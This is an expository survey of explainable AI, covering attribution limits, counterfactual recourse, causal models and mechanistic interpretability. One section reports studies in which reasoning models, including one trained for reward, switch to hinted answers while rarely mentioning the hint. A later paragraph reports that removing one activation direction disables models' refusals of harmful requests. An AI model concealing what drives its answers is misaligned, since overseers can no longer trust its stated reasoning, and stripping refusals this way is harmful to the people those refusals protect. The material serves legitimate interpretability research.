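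All of this correctly described the patients in the data, and it could be good for prediction in a similar hospital. But it would be dangerous as advice, because stopping insulin would not protect anyone's kidneys, and a smoker might conclude that smoking was harmless. Carriero and colleagues therefore call the output of such methods description rather than explanation, even for transparent models. That seems right about kidney disease but too sweeping about the model, because an insulin prescription does cause the program to predict a higher risk for a patient.

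### The direction of an effect

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attribution scores can't, in general, be trusted even for simple questions about the model, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score.

Suppose two models use only income, and both output 0.50 at the baseline income of 20,000 and 0.80 at 40,000. The first model's output rises steadily with income, while the second's peaks at 0.90 at an income of 35,000 and then falls. For a borrower who earns 40,000, any method whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline must give income a score of 0.30 in both models, because there is no other input. Yet a raise would help the borrower under the first model and hurt under the second.

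The theorem generalises this. It applies under the following conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline.
- The method is also linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that its own function would give it.
- The input can take a continuous range of values around the case in question, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
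- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with functions made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the conditions on the method. Now take any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling with income, and any rule for doing so from the scores. Let the sensitivity be the probability that the rule detects a falling model, and the specificity the probability that it clears a rising one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then:

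specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. No rule can beat guessing, because for every local behaviour and every score, some model in the family has that behaviour and gives the input that score.

This result describes the worst case, and training might never produce the models that cause it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time for certain baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost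 all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour the scores do recover, or to infinitesimal changes, for which the gradient is enough by definition. It also has little bearing on an input with only two values, such as a postcode that is either North or South, because it concerns inputs with many possible values. It limits only what a user can infer from the scores, not what anyone can find out about the model by other means.

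Instead of relying on attribution scores, an engineer can run the model again with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether an output depends on an input, assuming the output can't change faster than the input does. When one input moves by up to 0.05, five random trials detect a change of at least 0.01 in the output about 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Testing ten inputs at once takes about 20,000 trials. Most computers can easily run that many, but the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a loan applicant wants to know whether the model's output depends on her income, an engineer can change the income and rerun the model.

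### Testing the explanations

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. Explanations of models rarely undergo such a test. LIME and SHAP usually report a score without an error rate or any indication of how far from the case the score holds. If a model's output curves sharply near an applicant, a straight line fitted around her may slope upwards or downwards depending on how wide a neighbourhood the software uses. Anchors, one of the exceptions, looks for simple conditions, such as "income above 50,000 and no debts", under which the model's decision stays the same with at least a chosen probability.

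The complaint needs to be stated carefully. Conclusions drawn from a Shapley value need testing, but the value itself, if computed exactly, is the result of arithmetic and has no error rate. Testing a conclusion requires a case in which the right one is already clear.

In *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England employees, tested explanation methods on simulated data. The data had 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, and the target was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one version and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. Cickovic and Serafino trained four types of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance to each. They then compared the resulting rankings of the inputs with the true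 weights, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

With independent inputs, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true ones. With correlated inputs, agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation, and in some runs it was negative. Inputs from the true top three sometimes dropped out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino, whose views are their own and not the Bank's, concluded that the methods are unreliable under realistic conditions.

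This is a convincing warning against reading the scores as facts about the economy. It is weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe models, because the test compared the scores with the process that generated the data. When inputs are correlated, a network can predict well with weights quite unlike the true ones, and an explanation that described its behaviour perfectly would then do badly in this test. To tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault, one would also have to compare the rankings with how each model's output changes when its inputs are changed. Cickovic and Serafino recommend examining "what if" changes and reporting scores for groups of related inputs.

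### Changes that would have reversed the decision

Counterfactual explanations put the "what if" first. Instead of scoring the inputs, a program runs a counterfactual search. Given an original form ξ and a desired output y*, it looks for the form x that minimises

λ(f(x) − y*)² + δ(x, ξ)

where δ measures the distance between the two forms, and the program increases λ until the output is close enough to y*. The result is a sentence such as "You would have received the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher." As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes, such a sentence is always true of the model, because it reports an actual output. It avoids most of the trouble with attributions for this reason.

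An explanation may still be useless as advice. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) distinguishes between explaining why a lender refused an applicant and recommending how to get the loan in future, which is called algorithmic recourse. The applicant needs both. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the same distinction and gives the example of a student, who might be advised to work on derivatives and integrals. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) notes that a counterfactual explanation tells loan applicants what they need to achieve, but not how to achieve it.

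The difference matters because real variables move together. Suppose another lender computes its score from income and debts, in thousands:

score = 0.50 + 0.01 × income − 0.01 × debts

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000 scores 0.80, and the lender requires 0.85. The nearest successful application with the same debts has an income of 45,000. But if she has to borrow 5,000 for a car to reach a job that pays that much, her debts rise to 15,000 and her score is 0.80 again. If she would instead use 400 of every extra 1,000 to pay off debts, a raise of about 3,600 is enough.

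To get this right, one has to reason about this particular applicant, as *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues. Suppose that people's debts follow the equation

debts = 30 − 0.4 × income + u

where u stands for everything else about a person, such as thrift, and averages zero. If the lender sets a random person's income to 45, that person will have debts of 12 on average and score 0.83, which is too low. But the applicant's debts of 10 are 4 less than the equation gives for the average person on her income, so her u is −4. With an income of 45 she would have debts of 8 and score 0.87. The average effect of an intervention would have led the lender to discourage her wrongly. The right answer is a counterfactual one, at the top level of Pearl's hierarchy.

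Suppressors also cause problems for recommendations. In the example with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, the model x₁ − x₂ gives 1, and the decision switches at 0. The nearest point on the boundary is x₁ = x₂ = 3.5, so the recommendation is to lower x₁ by 0.5 and raise x₂ by 0.5. Neither change would affect the target z, because z causes x₁ and not the reverse. Similarly, a patient who treats a symptom may change the model's decision but still have the disease.

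A person can follow a recommendation and win the model's approval without improving the outcome the model is meant to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) argues that even recourse that takes full account of how the inputs affect one another can game the predictor, because it still aims at the model's approval. For example, adding keywords to a CV may impress a model that has found them in the CVs of good employees, but it doesn't make the applicant better at the job. The paper proposes recommending real improvements and designing the model so that it accepts the people who make them.

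In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala (2026) considers the consequences for lenders, who have to expect applicants to act on what they learn. An applicant might, for example, open dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. In tests on real and partly simulated credit data, models gave less incentive for such tricks when they accounted for how people's actions affect both their other features and their ability to repay. Lenders therefore have their own reason to care about causes, because if a model rewards such tricks, some applicants will soon use them.

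### Reasons that language models write

A language model can produce an explanation in ordinary words when asked, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text comes from the same kind of training as the answer, and it may leave out things that affected the answer, even though it reads like an account of how the model reached it.

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's stated reasons are complete by changing a detail in the question. Suppose the chatbot recommends refusing a loan when the form has a North postcode and granting it when the postcode is South, but cites only income both times. The postcode changed the recommendation, so the stated reasons are incomplete, however sensible they sound.

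In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hints almost always, but in most of the settings it mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

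Hints of this kind are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without them. The researchers asked pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. By their measure, this happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

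The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because a model may rarely contradict itself and still leave out a hint that changed its answer. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems, but the method can be used on any model. It can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not that a hint the model mentions changed its answer. Testing that requires removing the hint and asking again.

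### Whether every explanation needs a causal model

Nearly every error so far came from missing knowledge of causes, which suggests that XAI has been looking for the wrong thing. Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that it has. Karimi holds that there is a correct explanation to compare methods with, the structural causal model of the system in question, but that it is difficult to find. Other researchers often blame the field's disagreements on the lack of a correct explanation.

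Karimi groups the questions of XAI into six, two each about the data, the model and single decisions. They range from what explains the distribution of the data to why a decision would have differed with another input. Two theorems then connect the questions to causal models:

- Sufficiency: anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, if there are no causal loops and no unmeasured common causes.
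- Necessity: anyone whose causal model differs from the true one, in even a single equation or in the distribution of the background variables, will get at least one of the six wrong.

The theorems are less surprising than they sound. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so sufficiency follows almost immediately. The necessity theorem assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is very nearly its conclusion. Karimi denies that the result is a tautology and compares it to the best possible classifier in statistics, which nobody has but which defines what real classifiers approximate. This is a fair defence of setting a target, but it doesn't show that answering a particular question requires the whole causal model.

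Many questions about a model can be answered without knowing what causes what in the world. Answering "Would a South postcode have raised her score?" requires only the lender's program, which is a causal model that the lender already has in full. An economist with a mistaken theory of why people default could still answer it correctly. Karimi counts research on the inner workings of networks as an example of exact causal discovery, although the results still have to be simplified before people can follow them. Other questions aren't about causes at all. The data alone can show whether x₂ is associated with the target. This is enough to reject the idea that x₂ predicts the target by itself, even if nobody knows why the model uses it.

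For advice to applicants and patients, however, Karimi's case is strong, and so is the objection that the causal model is usually missing. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof by Karimi and co-authors that recourse in general requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which observational data can't supply. Karimi accepts that this replaces one hard problem with another, but would rather researchers worked openly on the hard problem than invented more methods that nobody can check. Karimi also accepts that scores based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns or possible biases when nobody plans to intervene.

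There may not be a single causal model to find. The variables in a photograph could be its pixels or the objects in it, and Karimi grants that no one way of dividing the world into variables is correct for everyone. The ground truth then depends on which variables someone chooses before looking for causes. Karimi also discusses the view that people explain things using ideas too rich for variables and equations to express easily, such as what a reasonable person would have done.

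A lender that doesn't know the causal model can still tell the second applicant how much more income she would need under different assumptions. If a raise wouldn't affect her debts, she needs 5,000 more to get the loan. If she would put 40% of the raise towards her debts, she needs about 3,600 more. If the extra income comes from a new job that requires a car loan of 5,000, and she pays off nothing, she needs 10,000 more. She probably knows which of these is true, but the lender can't tell from its records.

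## Interventions inside a neural network

Rerunning the lender's model with a South postcode shows that the postcode lowered the applicant's score, but not how the network used the postcode to compute the score. To find that out, an engineer has to change the numbers inside the network while it runs.

Networks suit this kind of experiment far better than brains do. A neuroscientist can record only a small fraction of a brain's neurons and can't return the brain to an earlier state. Despite what Grimsley says about surgical interventions, an engineer can read or overwrite any activation in a network and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that only the available computing power limits such experiments.

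According to an old argument from cognitive science, even unlimited access to a brain would not be enough to explain thought. Similarly, a table of the effects of changing each activation in a neural network would be about as unreadable as a list of the network's weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, therefore propose a short algorithm and test whether the network carries it out.

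### Swapping a value between two runs

Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. The answer is yes for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, and for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. It is no for a pair of diamonds and a smile with a frown. In symbols, the task is to decide whether (a = b) = (c = d), where a and b are the first pair and c and d are the second.

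The obvious algorithm has two inner variables, L and R. L is true if a = b, R is true if c = d, and the answer is yes if L and R are equal. A network might get the same answers in another way, so correct answers alone don't show that it computes L.

Consider a small network, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, in which each object is 0 or 1. Its first layer has four nodes:

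h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), h₃ = max(0, c − d), h₄ = max(0, d − c)

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, so that p is 0 if a = b and 1 if not, and q does the same for c and d. The later layers compute

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and the answer is yes if y = 0. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together hold L. An interchange intervention tests it in four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 1, 0, 1). Here p = 0, q = 1 and y = 0.01, so the answer is no.
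2. Run it on a source input, say (1, 0, 0, 0). Here h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = 0.01, so the answer is again no.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source run, 1 and 0. Now p = q = 1 and y = 0, so the answer is yes.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. L is false in the source run and R is false in the base run, so the algorithm's answer is also yes.

Both original answers were no, so the yes can't simply have come from copying an answer along with the values. A hypothesis can also fail this test. For example, if h₁ and h₂ stored the object a, the swap should have changed nothing, because a is 1 in both runs, but it changed the answer.

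Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The small network has 16 possible inputs, which give 256 pairs of base and source. The hypothesis about L matches the network on all 256 pairs, while the hypothesis about a matches it on 128, which is no better than guessing.

### Variables spread over several nodes

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some translation between them makes corresponding interventions have corresponding effects:

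τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Here i is an intervention on the network, τ turns activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω turns i into an intervention on those variables. The equation must hold for every intervention in a chosen set. In the small network, τ maps equal values of h₁ and h₂ to L being true, and ω turns "overwrite h₁ and h₂ with 1 and 0" into "set L to false". An algorithm that meets this condition can be used to work out what would have happened under those interventions, as Woodward requires of an explanation.

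Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own node. Suppose a network has two nodes, u = L + R and v = L − R, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. In the base run L = 1 and R = 0, so u = 1 and v = 1. In the source run L = 0 and R = 1, so u = 1 and v = −1. Swapping u changes nothing, and swapping v changes both L and R. But an engineer can swap L alone by first calculating L = (u + v)/2 and R = (u − v)/2. The engineer then replaces L with 0, its value in the source run, and converts back to get u = 0 and v = 0. This conversion is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations as new numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables.

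For a real network, nobody knows the right map in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others developed, finds a map by training. A researcher proposes an algorithm and decides how many of the new numbers to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. A program then performs many interchanges and adjusts the map in small steps, so that the network's answers after the interchanges agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's parameters stay fixed. Afterwards, the researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

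The original method allows only rotations. Let h be the list of a layer's activations, and let the rows of a matrix Q be k perpendicular directions of length one. In this notation, the swap that Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) describe in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* is:

h_new = h_base + Qᵀ(Q h_source − Q h_base)

This intervention changes the base run's position along the chosen directions to match the source run's and leaves all other directions alone. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers who studied a network trained to compute (a = b) = (c = d) found no separate groups of nodes for L and R, but they found both after applying a rotation.

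An algorithm often describes a real network only in part. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and asked in what order it adds them. Up to the fourth layer they could swap each number separately, so the network had not yet added any. By layer 11 only the total was left. Between these layers, "add the first two, then the third" fitted better than the other orders, probably because GPT-2 can't look ahead while it processes a number, but no order fitted completely. They improved the fit by assigning different inputs to different algorithms and leaving some inputs unexplained. With this method, a researcher can explain more inputs only by accepting lower accuracy.

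One hypothesis, that the layer holds the total, fit perfectly at every layer. This fit was uninformative because the 256 directions in the swap were enough to carry the input's entire effect on the output. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis if the swap replaces nearly everything that affects the output.

### When the map does the work

A more serious problem is that the alignment map might do the algorithm's work itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible function may serve as the map, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

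- The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, each possible output results from at least one setting of the activations.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

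The theorem covers swaps of values that actual inputs produce, as in the example above. Its conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random parameters almost certainly meet the second condition, ignoring rounding.

Each input produces different activations in a layer, so a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can encode the inputs so that, after any swap, converting back gives activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. Nothing in the network has to correspond to the algorithm's variables beforehand.

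Sutter and colleagues then trained a second, invertible neural network to serve as such a map. On (a = b) = (c = d), they reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80% for a small network whose own parameters were still random. They also studied four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, a text might mention that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet the interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for all four before the language models had been trained.

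If an untrained model can't identify names, an algorithm can hardly explain how it does so. The ability must have come from training the map. But the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and finding it can be difficult. When the proposed algorithm began by copying the first object, even the non-linear maps stayed at about 50%. Further experiments suggested that the second network was too small for this task.

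### What linear maps assume

Restricting the map to linear functions prevents the general collapse, because a linear map can turn and stretch the space of activations but can't bend it. The four possible pairs (a, b) form the corners of a square, with the matching pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear map therefore can't turn a and b into a single number that shows whether they are equal. If such a number appears along one direction of a layer, the network, not the map, has computed it. In the experiments with names, linear maps came close to full accuracy only after the 410-million-parameter model was trained, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

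Restricting the maps to linear ones relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network stores each variable along a direction or a flat set of directions. Networks don't have to work this way. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of the activations encodes a symbol and their size encodes its position. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that had turned out to be stored non-linearly, though researchers using linear tools would have been unlikely to find one. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss such variables, but lifting every restriction can lead them to find variables that aren't there.

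*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. Suppose one node in a language model is −3 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 3 if it is a woman, but nothing later in the network uses this node. Another node is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it determines whether the model continues with "is" or "are". "The man" then gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1). If we replace the position of "the man" along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with that of "the woman", the formula above gives activations of (0, 2), so the model continues with "are". The swap makes it look as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, even though the gender node has no effect on that choice.

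They call this a parasite feature. They proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found a less obvious case in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If the model stores the carry as a variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map produced the expected changes.

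The researchers then deleted the two directions that the map used. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after they deleted two random directions. The directions could control the answer, but the model barely needed them for ordinary addition. The model might still normally use them, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The result shows why a researcher should check both that changing a supposed variable changes the output and that removing it harms the model's performance.

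### How many explanations fit one small network

Even without contrived maps, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three nodes each, so they could list every circuit in it, meaning every subset of its nodes and connections. They called a circuit perfect if it still gave all the right answers after they removed everything else.

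They found 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to read each node in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, proposing two algorithms and looking for places in the network where either one reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. Two algorithms can compete here because, for example, one could compute "a or b" and "a and b" and check that the first is true and the second false, while another could compute "a without b" and "b without a" and check whether either is true.

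When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two nodes to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. The counts exaggerate the number of different algorithms, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. But if even two algorithms get perfect scores, the test doesn't pick out just one.

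Redundancy is one source of the problem, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Let the input X be 0 or 1, let A and B both copy X, and let the output be "A or B". A circuit with only A, only B, or both gives the right output for either input. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because the two single-node circuits are the same size. Intervening on A and B separately settles it. If X is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0 because it leaves A out. The same test on B excludes the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both nodes survives. The ambiguity in this example came from using too few interventions, so more experiments could resolve it.

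Researchers can't list all the circuits in a large model, but they have found competing circuits in these models too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The problem may be milder when a model is confident in its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when the model was uncertain and less common otherwise.

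Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics give the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. An engineer who only wants to control a network's output on familiar inputs can likewise use whichever explanation is convenient. But unlike the two formulations of mechanics, two algorithms that agree on every input so far may disagree on the next one.

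### Implementing an algorithm and explaining with it

Geiger and colleagues make new inputs central to their reply to the 2025 theorem. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it under some permitted class of maps, and they are inclined to permit any map. Even a contrived map gives control, because an engineer can use it to find what to change inside the network to get the result that the algorithm predicts. They accept that a network may implement a great many algorithms, but deny that each of these explains much.

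A good explanation, in their view, should also predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child succeeds with pairs of shapes and faces. If she does so by comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, this algorithm was too general a description of her ability. A map that works like a lookup table makes no prediction about arrows, because it has no entry for them.

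The experiments with language models support this. Sutter and colleagues found that interchange-intervention accuracy was perfect on new test sentences with familiar names, but low when they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. The new inputs therefore have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle a changed version of a task, such as prices in another currency.

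This is a good standard for explanations, but adopting it means giving up the idea that causal abstraction alone can identify *the* algorithm in a network. Two algorithms may also generalise equally well.

Another reply is to limit the map's complexity, or at least to report it. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map, with eight layers, scored nearly 100% before training began and at every stage afterward. Maps with one or two layers reached full accuracy only later in training. If a simple map succeeds on a trained model and fails on an untrained copy, it has probably found something that training created. A parasite feature might also pass this test, since it can combine directions that training created. Moreover, no principle determines how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same difficulty with probes, programs trained to read information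 out of activations, and never resolved it.

### Measuring how much a circuit accounts for

Even after researchers agree on a map and a set of interventions, they have to work out how many runs they need before they can trust the score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with error bounds that remain valid even if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good enough.

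One of Asiaee's examples is a set of circuits in GPT-2 Small for identifying names. They consist of attention heads, the separate attention calculations that each layer of a transformer performs side by side, of which this model has 144. The experiment starts with a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it, and records how strongly the model prefers the right name in each. It then copies the circuit's activations from the clean run into the corrupted one and measures how much of the preference returns:

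recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the preference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 3.8 after the copying, the copying recovers 5.8 of the 6 points lost, or about 97%. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average, and one of 3 heads recovered 96.4%. For the larger circuit, 102 runs were enough to establish with 95% confidence that recovery was at least 90%, and 357 runs were enough to establish that it was at least 95%.

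A score like this applies only to the interventions used to compute it. Asiaee also took a network that recognises handwritten digits and kept only half of the 512 nodes in one layer. When each remaining node had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. Asiaee says that the error bounds solve an estimation problem. They don't show that the chosen abstraction captures the right causal structure.

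He, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to seven larger language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. In one task, where the models had to name a country's capital, they ran a model on prompts about two countries, copied the outputs of a few attention heads from one run into the other, and checked whether the model now preferred the other capital. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, copying two heads was enough to switch the answer in more than 90% of cases, but copying any single head was not. Two models of the same family, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, needed three heads. All three models named capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy despite using different circuits. The result shows which heads carry the answer, but not how the model found it.

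Showing that some small set of heads is enough takes far fewer runs than showing that no smaller set is, because the first requires only one successful set. To show the second, He and colleagues had to rule out every smaller set, which took 100,000 to 300,000 runs when that meant testing all the pairs of heads in a model. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims that some small set of heads is enough. In their tests on GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, researchers who informally read the score off 100 prompts would have accepted it 38% of the time.

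In their most complete result, He and colleagues removed a single direction from the activations of five of the models. These models had refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, and after the removal they refused at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made them refuse between 94.5% and 99.8% of harmless requests. For these requests, one direction accounts for nearly all of the difference between refusing and complying, although the experiment doesn't show how the models recognise a request as harmful.

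Precise error bounds don't make up for a badly chosen score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) looked at pairs of circuits that a common faithfulness score had ranked in the wrong order. In one group of these pairs, the circuit with the better score performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on new inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were much the same for unrelated tasks, so they revealed little about any one task. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between inputs within the same task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices of method and concluded that the evidence for a circuit is not robust to such changes.

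If several descriptions fit each network, it may be easier to test whether two networks work in the same way than to describe how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose such a test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. If not, the two networks get a score near 1.

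Sun and Toneva first tried this on 600 networks that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the networks from six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On a task of identifying names, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The test does not require choosing one description, but it still relies on the assumption about linearity, because it measures how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into another's.

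### Two accounts of the postcode

Suppose the lender's engineer finds a node that carries the whole effect of postcode for people with the applicant's income and debts. The node's value is 0.6 when the postcode is North and 0.2 when it is South. Copying the 0.2 into the applicant's run raises her score from 0.80 to 0.90, and holding the node at 0.6 keeps her score at 0.80 even if her postcode is changed to South. This experiment, which anyone with the model file can repeat, establishes that her postcode lowers her score through this node.

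An interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% doesn't establish what the node stands for. The network may have learned a separate score for each district and use the node only to tell them apart. Or the node may be an estimate of s, the share of people with insecure jobs, from which the network computes the repayment rate as 0.95 − 0.25s. That also gives 0.80 in North, where s is 0.6, and 0.90 in South, where s is 0.2. Both algorithms predict the result of every swap between the two districts, so both have an accuracy of 100%.

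The engineer could set the node to 0.4, a value that neither district produces. The account based on jobs and an account in which the network moves smoothly between two learned scores both predict a score of 0.85. To choose between them, the engineer would need a further assumption about how networks store what they learn. Without that assumption, the lender can tell the applicant that her postcode lowered her score, but not that the network represented her job as insecure.

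## The purposes explainable AI is meant to serve

Whether an explanation of the decision to refuse the applicant is good depends on what someone wants to do with it. Knowing that her postcode lowered her score would help an engineer looking for a fault, but not an applicant who wants to become a safer borrower. People expect XAI to serve so many purposes that no single method is likely to suit them all, and some purposes don't require an explanation of the model.

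### What each purpose requires

Six purposes come up again and again in writing about XAI. They call for different kinds of causal knowledge:

| Purpose | Question about the loan | Causal account needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Why does the model give some reliable borrowers low scores? | Of the model |
| Control | What could the lender change in the model or its training to prevent this? | Of the model |
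| Scientific discovery | Why do people in North default more often? | Of the world |
| Calibrated trust | How far should a loan officer rely on a score of 0.80? | Neither, while conditions stay the same |
| Contesting a decision | Would correcting a mistake on the form have changed the outcome? | Of the model |
| Complying with rules | Can the lender show that it has met its obligations? | Depends on the rule |

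The lender can tell that the model has a fault just by comparing its scores with repayments. Finding the source takes experiments on the model. Recognising the source as a fault also takes some knowledge of borrowers, because an input that looks irrelevant may be correcting another one.

Discovery is an unusual purpose because an explanation can be partly wrong and still be useful. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, gives the example of a model that identifies cancerous moles. If an XAI method highlights a feature that nobody had connected with skin cancer, researchers can test whether the connection is real. The method only has to suggest a hypothesis, since the causal account of the disease comes from the later research.

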